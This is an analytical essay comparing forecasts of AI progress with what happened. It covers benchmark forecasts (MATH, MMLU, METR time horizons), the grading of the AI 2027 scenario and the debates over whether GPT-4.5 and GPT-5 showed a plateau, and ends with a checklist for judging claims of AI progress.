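The MATH and MMLU results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The best MATH score started at 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach about 52% by June 2025. It reached almost that level three years early. In log-odds, they expected a gain of 0.7 in the first year, and the actual gain was 2.6.

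Nearly all of that gain came on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due, when Google published the result for Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier.

The 2021 forecasts for the MATH dataset missed both the early jump with Minerva and how fast scores rose afterwards. The best score was 69.6% in June 2023, and the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8% at the end of 2024. From Minerva to the end of 2024, the log-odds of the best score rose by about 1.2 units a year, while the forecasts had implied about 0.7.

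The forecasters had some excuse, because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Eli Lifland, one of them, thought 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, without that limit, from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile for 2026, so it saw roughly a three-in-four chance that the record would still be lower four years later.

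Some forecasters adjusted quickly. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the next MATH result was slightly below his median for MATH and the MMLU result somewhat above his median for MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated the MMLU result. GPT-4 set that record, and one participant had not forecast MMLU because he had known the model's score for months. Some progress looks sudden to outsiders because companies know their results before they publish them.

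### What the expert panels expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) about a range of risks and technologies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probabilities they gave to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
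|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A general improvement in language models would raise all four of these scores, so the four surprises are not independent. But the participants were not cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the superforecasters expected machines to capture about 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend.

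Extending a trend works badly when people choose the wrong one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, the same pace as METR's original long-run trend for the 50% horizon. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the forecast period left.

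Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, blames a similar mistake for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes a mid-January forecast of the 50% time horizon for 2026 that looked too low by early March.

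A forecast can also miss by a wide margin when there is little data. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost at once. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. A model that would solve 15% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 6% of the time.

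Forecasts of slow progress have been more accurate about real-world effects than about test scores. Todd finds that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. He also finds that AI company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

### Different forecasts for the same results

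Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts 421 people made in a survey about AI progress by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The starting values below include the results OpenAI announced for o3 while the survey was open.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
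|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

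In 2025, AI improved less at software repair than forecast, while AI revenue far exceeded its forecast. The revenue forecast was too low partly because its starting value of $4.7 billion was outdated, relying on OpenAI's figure for August 2024. Even with a better starting value of $6.4 billion and growth at the top of the range that many respondents used, the forecast would have been about $19 billion, still far too low.

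The FrontierMath score of about 40% at the end of 2025 almost exactly matched the survey's forecast. But it was more than a year ahead of Todd's August 2025 forecast, which was only 32% for the end of 2026. Calling progress "faster than expected" therefore means little without saying whose expectation it was.

### How reality compared with *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI fully automates coding by early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its numerical predictions with what happened. They rated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means the same pace and 0.5 means half as fast.

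They put the overall pace at about 0.65. In July 2026 they raised this to about 0.75 after a preliminary look at newer data. The estimate also depends on the averaging method. Their preferred averages, over categories of prediction, ranged from 0.58 to 0.66, but the median over individual predictions was 0.84.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
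| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

At a constant 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would become about 32, and the events the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 0.75 times, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Progress was slower than the scenario predicted, but two-thirds of such an aggressive pace is still very fast.

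The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which version is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the project's originally published curve, which contained an error.

By November 2026 parts of the comparison had reversed. Todd notes that the largest AI company in the scenario was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.7, which put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. That is a striking miss, but the calculation relies on METR's rough guess about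 how much of the acceleration AI caused.

The scenario looks far too fast when compared with ordinary work inside AI companies. Naam estimates that agents can handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate, and that the scenario's curve overstates real task lengths more than 100-fold. But the curve was based on the scale of METR's tidy tasks, and the scenario included the caveat that real work could be quite different. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to apply the curve directly to office work, but it is a weak test of whether the scenario predicted METR's results correctly.

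### Diminishing returns from pre-training, late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Most of the evidence came from people who had seen unreleased models, so outsiders couldn't check it.

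OpenAI's perplexity figures, published two years later, largely support the claim about pre-training, as the company's base models barely improved through the end of 2025. But frontier models continued to improve on benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues report that between January and October 2025, the best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath.

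The reports were therefore right that gains from pre-training had stalled, but this did not mean that all progress was about to stall. OpenAI had shown another way to improve models two months earlier, when it released o1-preview. The stall in pre-training was also temporary, since the perplexity of OpenAI's models began to fall quickly in 2026.

### The reception of GPT-4.5, February 2025

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Many people took the release as confirmation that scaling had stopped working, because the model was much larger and more expensive but scored below o1 and did not set a new overall record.

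Wildeford pointed out that GPT-4.5 was never meant to set the overall record, because it had no reasoning training. It was the best model yet among those without that training. Comparing it with o1 showed which approach gave better results for the money, but didn't show that making the base model bigger had no benefit.

The critics were right about GPT-4.5 as a product, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers that July. When GPT-5 came out, Wildeford inferred from its speed that OpenAI had built it on a model smaller than GPT-4.5, either because the company wanted speed or because building on GPT-4.5 didn't help enough. A year after GPT-4.5's release, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run, though they were very unsure.

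AI as a whole kept improving over the year despite GPT-4.5's failure as a product. METR's best 50% time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same week as GPT-4.5, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Even the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was five times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### The verdicts on GPT-5, August 2025

The boldest claims of a plateau came after GPT-5's release. New Scientist wrote that its "modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* examined the evidence and noted that the Financial Times had cut off a quotation from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, just before he said that AI systems were still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper later updated its article.

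A New Scientist reporter wrote that GPT-5 improved less over GPT-4 on many benchmarks than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks he meant, he named MMLU and HumanEval, which were both close to saturation. GPT-5 scored 26 points higher than GPT-4 on HumanEval, but even a perfect score would have been a gain of only 33 points, about half of GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. Comparing point gains on these benchmarks would have shown a slowdown however good GPT-5 was.

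There was better evidence that GPT-5 was not a leap. It trailed Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2 and scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on Epoch AI's run of SWE-bench Verified. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who tests models, didn't find it noticeably better at mathematics. Wildeford also argued that GPT-5's modest advance was strong evidence against the fastest forecasts. OpenAI's demonstration of o3 in December 2024 had led some people to expect extremely fast gains from scaling up RL, and if they had been right, GPT-5 should have been a leap.

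GPT-5 was little evidence against the existing trend. Before METR tested it, Wildeford's model predicted a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR's original measurement was 2 hours 17 minutes, within that range.

In the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the ECI frontier rose by 16 to 19 points, depending on the edition of the index. That was a faster average pace than between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the claim that overall progress was slowing was wrong by this measure, as it was by METR's.

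Critics who doubted the models' reliability had a stronger case. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues still described success rates below 40% on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service. METR's 80% time horizon had barely grown between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. It then rose from under half an hour to about 3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. METR changed its tasks in between, so the size of that rise is uncertain, but the lag in reliability on its tests seems to have been temporary. Naam's estimates of 9 and 16 minutes suggest the problem persists in everyday research.

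### Why GPT-5 seemed such a small step

Experienced users compared GPT-5 with o3, released only four months earlier, but someone who had gone straight from GPT-4 would have noticed a much larger difference. GPT-5 could take in about 400,000 tokens, compared with at most 33,000 for GPT-4, and Obsolete puts its price per million tokens at $3.44, compared with $37.50 for GPT-4. OpenAI had also made GPT-5 much less surprising by releasing o1 and o3 under separate names. Wildeford thought, in hindsight, that o1 should have been called GPT-5.

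Many users also never used the strongest version. GPT-5 was a family of models with a router, software that chose one for each question. About 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, and Wildeford reported that they seemed to get no extended reasoning and that ChatGPT eventually switched them to a "mini" model. Obsolete adds that the launch had technical faults, that users couldn't tell which model had answered, and that OpenAI removed the older models without warning. Users could therefore correctly judge the GPT-5 they used to be mediocre and still know little about the best model.

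Models had little room left to improve on everyday questions. Suppose an old model answers 95% of someone's questions well and a new one answers 98%. A person who asks ten questions a week would notice a better answer about once every three weeks, even if the new model were vastly better at research mathematics. Wildeford thought that most people who compare chatbot answers on the public ranking site LMArena could no longer tell a good model from a great one. He still considered GPT-5 a real improvement for ordinary users because it was faster, easier to use and less prone to making things up.

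### A checklist for the next claim

The same questions apply when someone announces a leap.

- **Baseline:** Which earlier model is the comparison with? A claim about a company's progress needs its own previous models, including those with other names. A claim about the frontier needs the best model from any company. On the ECI, GPT-4.5 was 5 points behind o1 but 11 points ahead of GPT-4.
- **Time elapsed:** How much would the existing trend have added since that model? At the ECI's recent rate of 14 points a year, a gain of 2 points is normal after two months but would suggest a real slowdown after a year.
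- **Measure:** Does the evidence concern pre-training, reliability, one product or the best ability on a range of tasks? GPT-5 scored 96.7% on one customer-service simulation while the leading models were failing most tasks on others, so even two tests of similar work may not be interchangeable.
- **Scale:** Are equal gains equally hard? Todd had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, but near the bottom of a benchmark both roughly double the odds of success.
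- **Saturation:** What is the largest gain the test could have shown? A claim of a plateau needs a test on which a much better model would have had room to score much higher.
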